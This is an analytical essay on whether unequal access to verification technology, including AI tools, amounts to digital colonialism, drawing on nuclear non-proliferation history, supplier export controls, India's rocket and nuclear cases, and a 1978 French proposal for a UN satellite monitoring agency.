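# Equal access to AI verification technology and the charge of digital colonialism

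## What verification is, and what the charge of digital colonialism means

Verification means judging whether a party to an agreement is keeping it, using evidence gathered for that purpose. Arms control depends on it, because a state that gives up weapons wants to know that its rivals have given up theirs. The equipment for collecting and reading the evidence (satellites, sensors, laboratories and now AI systems) is expensive, and a few states and companies own most of it. Everyone else has to trust the owners' findings, buy the equipment, or go without. Critics of the technology industry call this kind of dependence digital colonialism. Whether the term fits verification depends on what the poorer parties lack.

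Suppose two neighbours, one rich and one poor, agree that each will keep no more than fifty missile launchers. Monitoring means gathering evidence through photographs from orbit, visits to bases and the lists of launchers that the two governments exchange. Verification means judging from that evidence whether each side has kept the agreement. If the photographs show fifty-two long vehicles at the poor country's bases, someone has to decide whether the extra two are launchers, fuel trucks or wooden decoys, and whether an excess of two matters. People can reach different verdicts from the same photographs, so it matters who interprets them as well as who takes them.

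In this example the rich neighbour took the photographs with its own satellites. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, sensors and intelligence with which a state watches others without their help. The poor neighbour has none. It can ask to visit the other side's bases or rely on an inspectorate, an international body with its own inspectors. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards (inspections and accounting) check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. An inspectorate's verdict at least does not come from a rival, though the inspectorate also has to get its tools from others.

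### Two meanings of "AI verification technology"

"AI verification technology" can mean AI that helps to check an agreement on any subject, such as a program that compares this month's satellite photographs of a missile base with last month's and marks each new building. It can also mean a tool, with or without AI, that checks an agreement about AI. If states agreed to cap the computation used to train any single model, a meter that logs the work of the chips in a data centre would qualify. The two meanings can overlap, as when an AI system analyses the meter's logs.

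Using AI to verify and verifying AI itself distribute power differently. When AI interprets evidence such as photographs, inspectors depend on the model's developer, which raises the worry that a few developers would control the inspectors. When AI is what's being inspected, most countries have few large data centres to inspect, so their difficulty would be trusting a finding that someone else's machines are within the limits, rather than proving that their own are.

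### Four levels of access

"Equal access" to verification can mean several very different things. Kestria, an invented country, has two million people and no space programme. It belongs to a twelve-state treaty that bans missile bases near shared borders, and the treaty's secretariat sends every member every satellite photograph it receives. Kestria therefore has the same access to data as the largest member.

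Kestria has no access to tools. Two of the bigger members own the satellites and decide where the cameras point and how sharp the pictures are. Kestria might hope for technology transfer, in which states that have equipment, designs or know-how pass them to states that do not. But a camera that can find a missile base can also help target one, and states that export such equipment often form supplier groups, which agree on what their members will not sell.

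Kestria also lacks access to analysis. Forty thousand photographs arrive each month, and its defence ministry has two people to look at them. A foreign company runs the AI model that sorts the photographs. Kestria gets a list of suspicious sites, but it cannot rerun the model with different settings or find out what was left off.

Then the model marks a Kestrian quarry as a launch site. A council of the five members who pay for the satellites decides whether this is a breach. Kestria has the photographs behind the accusation, but it has no seat on the council, and the treaty gives it no recourse, meaning no power to challenge a finding against it. Kestria therefore lacks the fourth level of access, which is access to decision and recourse.

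A state could reach one level of access without reaching all the levels below it. For example, a state with a seat on the council but no analysts would vote on other people's reading of the evidence. In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) propose four comparable tests of fairness for the AI economy at large: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in standards, and whether poorer countries build up capacity. The four levels of access do not cover costs, but it is fair to add them, since inspections take up an inspected state's staff time, disrupt its work and expose its secrets, whatever its access to the results.

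### Digital colonialism and data colonialism

The term "digital colonialism" predates the current argument about AI. Couldry and Mejias (2021) note in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* that Casati used it in 2013. In *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, Nothias (2025) finds even earlier precedents for the critique and credits digital rights activists from the Global South with helping to develop it.

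Michael Kwet developed the idea of digital colonialism most fully. *Digital colonialism* (Kwet, 2019) uses South Africa as a case study to argue that US multinationals exercise imperial control over the digital world's software, hardware and network connections, which lets them extract rent and collect data. In a later essay for the Transnational Institute, also called *Digital colonialism*, Kwet defines the term as the use of digital technology for the "political, economic and social domination of another nation or territory".

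The essay's best argument about how digital colonialism works is that cloud computing weakens free software licences. Such a licence gives a user the right to study a program and change it, but a user who sees only the output of a program running on a company's servers has no copy to study or change. Dependence also grows through habit. Microsoft has contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments, and Kwet expects that pupils who grow up on one firm's software will later prefer it as developers. The cloud argument also applies to a treaty, because Kestria, like a cloud customer, receives only the output, a list of suspicious sites from a model it cannot open.

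Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two scholars of communication, mean something else by the similar phrase "data colonialism". In their 2018 article *Data colonialism*, they use it to describe turning human life into data for profit. They compare this to the original colonial seizure of land, and argue that it may prepare the way for a new stage of capitalism, as the first colonial seizures did for industrial capitalism. Thatcher and colleagues had used the same phrase as a metaphor in 2016. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) insist that they mean it literally, because they see the essence of colonialism as its long-run function of taking resources and making the taking seem normal.

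The two accounts disagree about who colonises whom. Kwet argues that the United States dominates other countries through its companies, and that China is a minor player outside its own borders. He cites the political economist Sean Starrs, who puts the US share of profits in software and IT services at 76 percent and China's at 10 percent. Couldry and Mejias argue that data colonialism has two poles, China and the West, and can happen anywhere, including in rich countries. They object that Kwet's theory could be read as describing ordinary surveillance capitalism (the business of profiting from personal data) in a formerly colonised setting. One could answer that his version is more useful for disputes between states because it includes a dominating country and a dominated one.

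Neither account was developed with treaties in mind. Mirca Madianou's "technocolonialism", which Couldry and Mejias also discuss, is closer to the treaty case. Madianou studied humanitarian work, where agencies with benevolent aims collect data on refugees. She argues that they extract value and sort populations in the process. An international body can therefore face the charge even when its cause is good. For verification, digital colonialism can be defined more narrowly than in any of these theories, as the charge that foreign control of a country's digital technology repeats the dependence and extraction of colonial rule.

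### The charge against verification

Applied to treaties, the charge can be put as an argument:

1. Judging compliance takes sensors, software and computing that a few states and companies own. Every other party depends on foreign tools.
2. Those tools carry sensitive data about the inspected country, its bases and factories and perhaps its computer networks, out to the owners.
3. The owners, or governments close to them, write the rules. They settle what counts as evidence, what counts as a breach and what the software looks for.
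4. A weak state has no power to refuse. Staying outside costs it trade, technology or protection, and satellites watch it whether it signs or not.
5. A country that depends on another's technology, gives up its data, lives under rules it did not write and cannot refuse them stands to the other as a colony stood to its ruler.

Therefore verification with such tools is a form of digital colonialism.

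The first four premises are factual claims whose truth will vary from treaty to treaty. Kwet's work supports the first most strongly. Couldry and Mejias's theory supports the second less than it may seem to, because it concerns data that somebody turns into profit, and a treaty body does not normally sell its photographs. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, of May 2026, fits better. Christian Today's *Pope warns of digital neocolonialism* reports that the encyclical condemns extracting personal and national data for economic or geopolitical advantage, and calls the health and genetic records of weaker nations the "rare earths" of the digital age. This version covers a government that learns the layout of a rival's bases through an inspection, because the government gains a geopolitical advantage even though it makes no money.

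The most useful remark on the third premise comes from the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun's *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech* (2025), a review of Mejias and Couldry's 2024 book *Data Grab*. Arun doubts that data resembles land or oil, since it has no raw form before someone records it. The harm may lie in the categories used to record it, and recording data badly is like rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. In verification, these categories include "launch site" and "quarry". A model trained mostly on other countries' quarries could misread Kestria's even if nobody had taken anything from Kestria.

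### Objections and replies

Many critics dispute the fifth premise, and their plainest objection is that states consent to inspection. Colonised peoples did not choose their rulers and could not opt out of their rule, whereas states sign treaties, get something in return (their neighbours submit to inspection too) and can usually leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a party withdraw on three months' notice. Antonio Casilli, whose work Couldry and Mejias summarise, warned in 2017 against treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial. He added that careless use of the word portrays countries with a colonial past as mere victims with no agency. A government that has bargained hard over an inspection clause might well object to being described that way.

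Defenders of the term answer that a state's signature does little to prove it chose freely. The Wire's *The Cancellation of RightsCon 2026 Reveals the Illusion of Digital Sovereignty* argues that Zambia, the intended host of that digital rights conference, had full formal sovereignty but lacked the power to resist outside pressure. Arun points out that law enabled slavery and the colonial seizure of land, so the legality of an arrangement does not by itself show that it isn't colonial. On exit, Couldry and Mejias argue that it matters little whether one person deletes an app when the whole social order runs on data. This argument applies only loosely to states, since a state that leaves a treaty does keep the inspectors out. It applies much better to national technical means, which are used without the monitored state's consent and which that state cannot opt out of.

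The objection from consent therefore defeats the charge of colonialism against treaties in general, but the charge may still hold against particular treaties. One can investigate what a state would lose by refusing to join. A state that would lose only a little prestige has consented in the ordinary sense, but this is doubtful if it would lose its supply of reactor fuel or advanced chips.

A related dispute is whether colonialism requires violence. Segura and Waisbord argued in 2019 that data companies' methods are not colonial because they lack colonialism's physical brutality, and preferred the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial rule itself came to replace force with other means, including law and "scientific" data collection. Historically minded critics find this sort of answer inadequate. Stefano Calzati, in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, argues that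 the theory treats colonialism as a fixed essence, cut off from its material history. Halpern, in a commentary on Azadeh Akbari's "Uneven Datafication", accepts the link between data and colonial history but wants scholars to trace particular colonial institutions and archives instead of comparing past empires with platforms in general. The same approach seems right for verification, since reporting that a treaty body trains no analysts from its poorer members is more informative than comparing it to the British Empire.

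The other main objection is that the word can protect governments from scrutiny. In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the Indian conglomerate Reliance, invoked Gandhi and called for a movement against "data colonisation". He urged Prime Minister Modi to bring Indian data back under Indian ownership (The Week, 2019). Reliance, which owns a very large telecoms business, stood to gain. Dutta and Mazumdar (2025), in *Our data ourselves*, treat the episode as typical of how a state and a domestic corporation speak against foreign extraction while obscuring the state's surveillance of its citizens. The Internet Democracy Project's *The seduction of data sovereignty in India* gives the example of a draft data protection bill that would have required companies to keep a copy of Indians' personal data inside the country, where the government could reach it more easily for surveillance.

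One reply is that weaker groups can still make good use of digital sovereignty even though powerful governments misuse it. SDG Action's *Digital sovereignty can further human rights* concedes that authoritarian governments cite the idea to justify internet shutdowns and censorship such as China's Great Firewall, but notes that the Māori of New Zealand have used it to have their health data collected and stored in line with their own values. Even Dutta and Mazumdar keep the idea of data sovereignty and look for better versions of it among civil society activists. The Wire suggests asking whose rights a piece of infrastructure serves, as well as who controls it.

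The danger is greater in arms control than in data protection, because a government that is cheating has an obvious reason to call the inspectors colonialists, and a government with a real grievance may use the same words. The four levels of access give a rough way to tell them apart. If Kestria's complaint is honest, it can name changes that would settle it, such as a seat on the council, training for its analysts, or an independent review of the quarry. All of these would leave the inspections in place and make their findings harder to dispute. A government that will accept only the inspectors' departure gives outsiders less reason to believe it. This test does not require anyone to guess at motives, but it is imperfect, because an honest state might also have secrets worth keeping.

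### How few hold the computing and write the rules

For AI, the truth of the first premise depends partly on what is counted. The most extreme figures are for manufacture. Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which large AI models run, in the third quarter of 2024, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. That figure, which comes from the market researcher Jon Peddie Research, is only a rough guide to AI chips because graphics processors also include cards for video games. Computing for rent is nearly as concentrated. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control over two thirds of the world's cloud market, according to a 2023 estimate by Lynn and colleagues that UNCTAD also cites.

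Location gives a more mixed picture. Effoduh and colleagues cite figures from Landry Signé (2023) of more than 2,500 data centres in the United States and about 150 in all of Africa. Africa has 18 percent of the world's people and under one percent of its data centre capacity. They also cite a 2024 Tony Blair Institute estimate that the United States and China host nearly half of the most advanced AI chips, which leaves about half in other countries. Verification depends on the distinction between where the machines are and who makes them, because inspectors work where the machines are, while a supplier's leverage comes from making them.

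These computing figures all date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have built a great deal since. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, cites Reuters's December 2025 figure of over $1.5 trillion in global AI investment, most of it in a handful of large economies. The paper also gives the International Telecommunication Union's 2025 figures for internet use, which are 94 percent of people in high-income countries and 23 percent in low-income countries.

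Skilled people are also scarce, in rich countries as well as poor ones. According to a study by Ahmed and colleagues, cited by UNCTAD, the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 70 percent in 2020. An inspectorate that wants its own analysts has to compete with industry to hire them.

The standard figure on who writes the rules is that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of seven major international AI governance initiatives. The UN's AI Advisory Body made the count in its 2024 report, and UNCTAD repeats it. The seven are the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

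The count of 118 countries describes 2024 and leaves out the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted that year and which Danish regards as a process that the Global South helped to shape. The 118 had no part in writing the early definitions, which the drafters of a later treaty would probably draw on. They have not lost a vote on any findings, because none of the seven initiatives creates an inspectorate. Only one of the seven, the Council of Europe's convention, is legally binding on its parties. Nine countries and the European Union signed it in September 2024, and no African or Latin American state was among them.

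## Nuclear and rocket technology: the promise of transfer and the supplier groups

Governments have argued for more than fifty years over who may have nuclear technology and who must open it to inspectors. Nearly every country belongs to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most joined on the understanding that they would give up nuclear weapons and let inspectors in, and get help with nuclear power in return. The states that export the technology then formed supplier groups. Many developing countries see those groups as a breach of the bargain, and their complaint closely resembles the charge of digital colonialism.

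### What each article demands

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify, and no country that first exploded a device later can.

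In Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all parties except the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive. Article I forbids the five to hand weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear state make them, which only requires them to protect a monopoly they already have.

Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, including inspections, on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Those that were founding parties had to start negotiating their agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring the agreements into force within eighteen months of starting. The article does not require the five nuclear states to accept inspections. All five have since offered some civilian sites for inspection, but they choose which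 ones. Article III also bars every party from sending nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material will be under safeguards.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". All parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those in a position to help must do so, with due consideration for developing areas. The article sets no quantities, prices or dates, so it does not entitle a country that cannot buy a reactor to any particular one.

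Article V, now mostly forgotten, was more specific. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and the treaty promised non-nuclear states the benefits at a low charge that excluded research costs. Nobody ever delivered these benefits, but the recipients would have got the explosion without the device, much as Kwet's cloud customers get a program's output without the program.

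Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and provides no inspectors to measure progress. Amending the treaty would be hard, because Article VIII requires approval from a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

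Articles II and III are therefore explicitly unequal. Articles IV and VI bind every country in the same words, but their vagueness makes them unequal too. A country that keeps inspectors out breaks a duty with a timetable, but one that modernises its arsenal can maintain that it is still negotiating in good faith, and one that refuses to sell a reactor can maintain that the exchange was the fullest possible.

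### How the suppliers organised

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke none of its rules, and its suppliers concluded that the rules had a gap. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy".

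Exporters already had one forum, the Zangger Committee, which kept a list of goods that suppliers should sell only under safeguards. But the list covered equipment and materials, not know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and stayed out of the committee. Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large, public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear countries, and he chose the meeting. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

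Their first guidelines, agreed that autumn, called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Enrichment concentrates the fissile part of uranium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Both processes serve power stations but can also produce material for the core of a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that the earlier list was consistent with the treaty's restrictions and that the group added these technologies to it.

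In 1975, French officials worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, according to the National Security Archive. A State Department paper of July 1974, also among the Archive's documents, warned that the spread of nuclear capabilities would give other countries a "sense of greater independence" and reduce American influence. That warning supports the suspicion that the controls were meant to keep countries dependent. But the paper's main argument was that more nuclear powers would make nuclear war more likely, and the US government may have sincerely feared war while also valuing its influence.

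The controls grew after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered how far Iraq, a treaty member under safeguards, had got with a secret weapons programme. According to the group's own history, which circulates as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the members added a second list in 1992 for dual-use goods, industrial items that can also help to make a bomb. They also made "full-scope" safeguards a condition of supply, so a country outside the treaty had to open all its nuclear plants to inspection, not only the imported ones. (Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar condition for imports of advanced AI chips.) In 1994 the group added a principle that exporters should refuse a sale, even to a treaty member, unless they were satisfied that it would not contribute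 to proliferation.

### Whether the controls break Article IV

Developing countries repeated their case at the treaty's review conference in 2026. In the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the treaty members of that bloc, which consists mostly of former colonies, complain of "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and of "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". They claim a right to the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. Their legal argument is roughly that Article IV grants a right without discrimination, and Article III already guards against its abuse through IAEA inspections. In their view, a country that passes inspection has met its side of the bargain, and exporters who answer to nobody else restrict its treaty right when they add further conditions.

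The Non-Aligned Movement accepts IAEA inspections. In its statement, it expresses full confidence in the agency's impartiality, calls the agency the sole competent authority for verifying safeguards, and asks for more funding for the agency's technical cooperation. The Movement's complaint does well on a rough test of honesty, which is whether a complaint names changes that would settle it and leave the inspections in place.

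The suppliers answer that Article III.2 of the treaty makes each party responsible for its exports, and a working paper that the Zangger Committee (2026) submitted to the same conference relies on that clause. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also say that each of them decides on licences case by case under its own law. Most of them import nuclear goods themselves and have to give the same assurances as anyone else. In the document that the IAEA circulated, they maintain that they have refused few treaty members and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

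That last claim would greatly strengthen the suppliers' case if outsiders could check it, but the document gives no count of refusals and the group keeps its meetings confidential. The suppliers have a better case for the 1992 rule, because a committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference had recommended full-scope safeguards and the treaty's whole membership endorsed them in 1995. The membership has not similarly endorsed the special restraint on enrichment, the control that non-aligned states resent most. Iraq's example also weakens the claim that passing inspections should be enough, since Iraq had been passing them.

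The wording doesn't settle the dispute, because "fullest possible" lets a supplier judge that a sale is too dangerous without specifying how much danger is too much. The complaint about procedure is better founded. The group adopts its guidelines by consensus among 48 governments, and a new member must be able to supply controlled goods or at least have them pass through its territory. South Africa is the only African member, and there are none from Southeast Asia. Malta and Iceland have never had a power reactor, but they help set the rules for selling one to Indonesia, which has none either. The suppliers write that they understand these concerns. According to ORF, an Indian think tank, the group also made a more cosmetic change, replacing the term "membership" with "participation" after outsiders called it a cartel or a club.

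### The exception for India

In July 2005 the United States and India announced they would resume civil nuclear trade. The full-scope rule prevented this because India had a weapons programme that it did not intend to open to inspection, so the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an exception. When the group met in Vienna in September 2008, several governments resisted. Pacific Forum (2019) recounts that India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, then issued a statement renewing India's moratorium on nuclear tests and promising not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. The holdouts gave way, and the group waived the paragraphs of its guidelines that barred the trade.

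The Nuclear Suppliers Group took note of India's pledges but did not explicitly make the waiver conditional on India keeping them. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted that the text did not directly mention future tests. The Embassy of India (2008) published a statement welcoming a "clean waiver".

India had by then tested again, in 1998. It agreed to put fourteen of its twenty-two power reactors under inspection and kept the rest closed to inspectors. A treaty member such as Indonesia has to open all its nuclear facilities to qualify for the same trade. The exception had some value for non-proliferation, since it brought more Indian reactors under safeguards and tied India to the group's export rules. It also gave the non-aligned states a second grievance, which is in tension with the first. They want fewer restrictions on themselves but a total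 ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty whose facilities are not under safeguards. India, a founder of their movement, is the best-known beneficiary of such transfers.

The waiver let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no say in the group's decisions. India and Pakistan have both applied to join, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the group has turned them down each time because they are outside the treaty.

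### The Russian rocket engines

While the nuclear suppliers were tightening their rules, India also faced restrictions from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the seven large Western economies had set up in April 1987. Its members agreed to a strong presumption against selling any rocket that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, or its major parts. The limit applied to satellite launchers as well as missiles, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead.

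India wanted to launch heavy communications satellites and needed a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen and produces more thrust per kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet space export agency, for engines and the technology to make them. The United States objected that the sale broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to the regime, but American law allowed penalties against foreigners who traded in goods the regime covered. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations, cutting them off from American government contracts and licensed technology.

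Indian officials replied that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles. Their propellants boil away unless kept extremely cold, so crews have to fuel the rocket shortly before launch, in view of enemy satellites. This is a good argument about the engine, but India had already used space technology in a missile. The Agni, tested in 1989, included a stage from the country's first satellite launcher. Many Indians also suspected that Washington wanted to keep a cheap competitor out of the satellite launch business.

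Russia had inherited the contract and badly needed Western goodwill, so in July 1993 it gave in and dropped the transfer of technology. That September it agreed to observe the regime's guidelines, and the United States let it take part in commercial launches and work on the space station. India eventually received seven finished engine stages but no designs, and flew the first in 2001. Its own version failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, two decades after the revised deal. India joined the regime in 2016.

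ORF notes that all four main export control regimes, including the missile one, are informal arrangements among like-minded countries with no treaty behind them. Nobody had promised India rocket technology, so withholding it broke no promise. India also could not earn the technology by accepting inspection, because the missile regime has no inspectorate. A nuclear exporter can sell a reactor and rely on the IAEA to monitor the fuel, but an exporter of rocket engines has only the buyer's word, which makes refusal the safe choice. The lack of inspectors therefore made technology harder for India to get, although supporters of the colonialism charge tend to treat inspection as one more burden on the weak.

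### Whether exclusion teaches states to build their own

Critics of unequal regimes argue that if the rules exempt countries that already have a technology, and having it brings standing, excluded countries will conclude that they gain more by acquiring it than by complying. Their usual example is India, which refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and then a cryogenic rocket engine, and ended up with a trade waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group and a seat in the Missile Technology Control Regime.

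Indian officials did complain of inequality. In a top-secret note to the prime minister, Husain (1968), in *NPT and Security Assurances*, listed four objections to the draft treaty: it did not stop existing arsenals from growing, lacked a real link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work by countries without weapons, and imposed inspection on those countries alone. But Husain described these as the objections India had stated publicly. Nine days later another adviser, Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, recommended judging the treaty "in terms of our own interests". MP-IDSA's *NPT@50*, from an Indian defence institute, concludes from the archives that India used idealist language to cover its pursuit of national interest, and gives weight to domestic demands for a bomb after China began testing in 1964.

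The two explanations are compatible, because the treaty's inequality hurt India's security as well as its pride. China had first tested a bomb a little over two years before the treaty's cut-off date, so the treaty classed it as a nuclear-weapon state and exempted it from inspection. India would have opened its own plants to inspectors and got nothing in return from China, the neighbour it feared most and had fought in 1962. Thirty years later, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998) defended India's new tests by citing both the nuclear powers' failure to disarm and the threat from China and Pakistan. Domestic politics also played a part, since the governing Bharatiya Janata Party had campaigned for nuclear weapons and tested within two months of taking office.

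Most countries without such a neighbour drew a different lesson from the same treaty. It has 191 parties, and of those that joined without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has since built them. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of thirty or forty nuclear-armed states. Nobody can test that figure, and most members could never have built a bomb anyway. West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Sweden are more informative cases because they had the industry to build one, and all four stayed non-nuclear. Three of them had an American security guarantee, so the treaty alone does not explain their restraint.

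Argentina and Brazil are the best comparison with India. They too called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join for decades, and ran enrichment programmes outside full safeguards. In 1991 they founded a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and both later joined the treaty. Each gained knowledge of what its neighbour was doing, at less cost than an arms race. The treaty could still give them this despite exempting the five great powers, because each feared its neighbour more than it feared an attack by any of the five.

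Other countries' experience also counts against the idea that defiance gets rewarded. Pakistan stayed out of the treaty and tested in 1998, and it has no waiver. North Korea is under heavy UN sanctions. India's waiver probably owed less to its defiance than to its large market and its usefulness to Washington as a counterweight to China, which few other excluded countries could offer.

The argument is stronger as a claim about technology than about weapons. Denial did push India to develop its own engine, and an American official who reviewed the nuclear guidelines in the 1970s conceded, in a document the National Security Archive published, that they could not prevent "indigenous" development. But a twenty-year delay may be most of what suppliers want from a control.

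### The bargain in 2026

The treaty's members meet every five years or so to review it. The 2026 conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. The immediate cause was a paragraph on Iran, whose dispute with the IAEA over access and undeclared material had been running for years. Elbahtimy, who watched the last day, describes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) how the United States insisted on mentioning Iran's breaches of its safeguards duties and Iran refused. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the text to a decision. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran also blocked agreement on saving the part about improving future reviews.

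The drafts reveal more than the collapse, because they record what the treaty's five nuclear-armed states would accept in writing. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last, which no longer included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely, or the criticism of states that were expanding and modernising their arsenals. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, add that the five would not even reaffirm the "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals that they had given in 2000.

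One change directly concerned monitoring. Earlier drafts would have required the nuclear-weapon states to report on their own compliance to the other members in every review cycle and discuss the reports in open session. According to Elbahtimy, the last draft limited this to the next cycle, moved it to a closed session and dropped the discussion. Even this weaker version never took effect, because the document was not adopted. The reporting would have been very mild scrutiny compared with what Article III requires of the other members.

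The largest arsenals now face less scrutiny than they did a generation ago. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian. An assessment published by Uppsala University (2026) calls it almost impossible to argue that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are meaningfully upholding any of its three parts (disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use). Six months after the conference, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions across all three.

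Recent wars have also weakened the case for staying in the treaty. The United States and Israel have attacked Iran, a member, twice since June 2025. Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, so it is a poor example of a compliant state being attacked. But Sethi and Samudra expect non-nuclear states to reconsider their security because the use of force against them by nuclear-armed states is becoming more accepted. Sethi and Samudra still want to preserve the treaty because they think nobody could negotiate one like it today. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five at the close that it was wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain if the five did not.

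### Access on the four levels

The IAEA keeps the raw results of inspections confidential and reports its conclusions to member governments, so a small country sees roughly what a large one sees through this channel, though the large one also has national technical means. Members are treated much less equally in what they have to disclose, because non-nuclear states account for their nuclear material by the gram while the five recognized nuclear-weapon states disclose what they choose.

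Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology, but suppliers restrict the most sensitive parts of it. The treaty does not promise individual members inspection tools, and access to these is poor. Lacking the technology also makes inspection harder, since a country with no nuclear industry has few people who could judge whether a neighbour's enrichment hall is what the neighbour claims. The Non-Aligned Movement asks for help in training workers who can safeguard nuclear energy as well as produce it. Such training would cost little and carry less risk than exporting centrifuges.

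The regime works best at the level of analysis, where an international staff interprets the evidence. The states that complain most about the suppliers express trust in this staff in their public statements. The agency's growing use of commercial software might change this, but that is a separate question.

Equal access is weakest in decision-making and recourse. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members and includes many developing countries, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. It can refer the case to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto. An accused state may put its case to the Board, and the standard agreement sends many other disputes to arbitration. But it exempts the finding a state would most want to contest, which is the Board's finding that the IAEA cannot verify that the state has diverted no material.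 The supplier groups offer even less recourse, because a country they refuse has no international body to appeal to.

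## The 1978 proposal for a UN satellite monitoring agency

In the 1970s the IAEA's inspectors counted nuclear material, but no international body counted missiles or bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's, and every other country had to rely on their reports. In 1978 France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would begin by analysing photographs from the two powers' satellites and later operate its own. The plan won large majorities at the United Nations in 1978, 1979 and 1982, but the agency was never created.

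### Two states with satellites

Under the SALT agreements of 1972, which limited strategic weapons, Washington and Moscow relied on national technical means, including satellites, to check each other. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. In a memorandum to the UN General Assembly, the French Government (1978) wrote that, as a result, two countries could observe the earth's surface wherever and for as long as they chose. A country such as Austria or Kenya would probably have learned that one of them had cheated only if the other chose to disclose it.

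The two powers had also settled whether such observation was lawful. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) recounts that the Soviet Union at first campaigned at the UN to have reconnaissance satellites declared illegal, but in September 1963 its delegate gave a speech without the usual objections. By then the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance programme, and that July Khrushchev had offered to show satellite photographs to the Belgian foreign minister. The Soviet change of position meant that countries still seeking a right to refuse observation from orbit had lost their most powerful ally.

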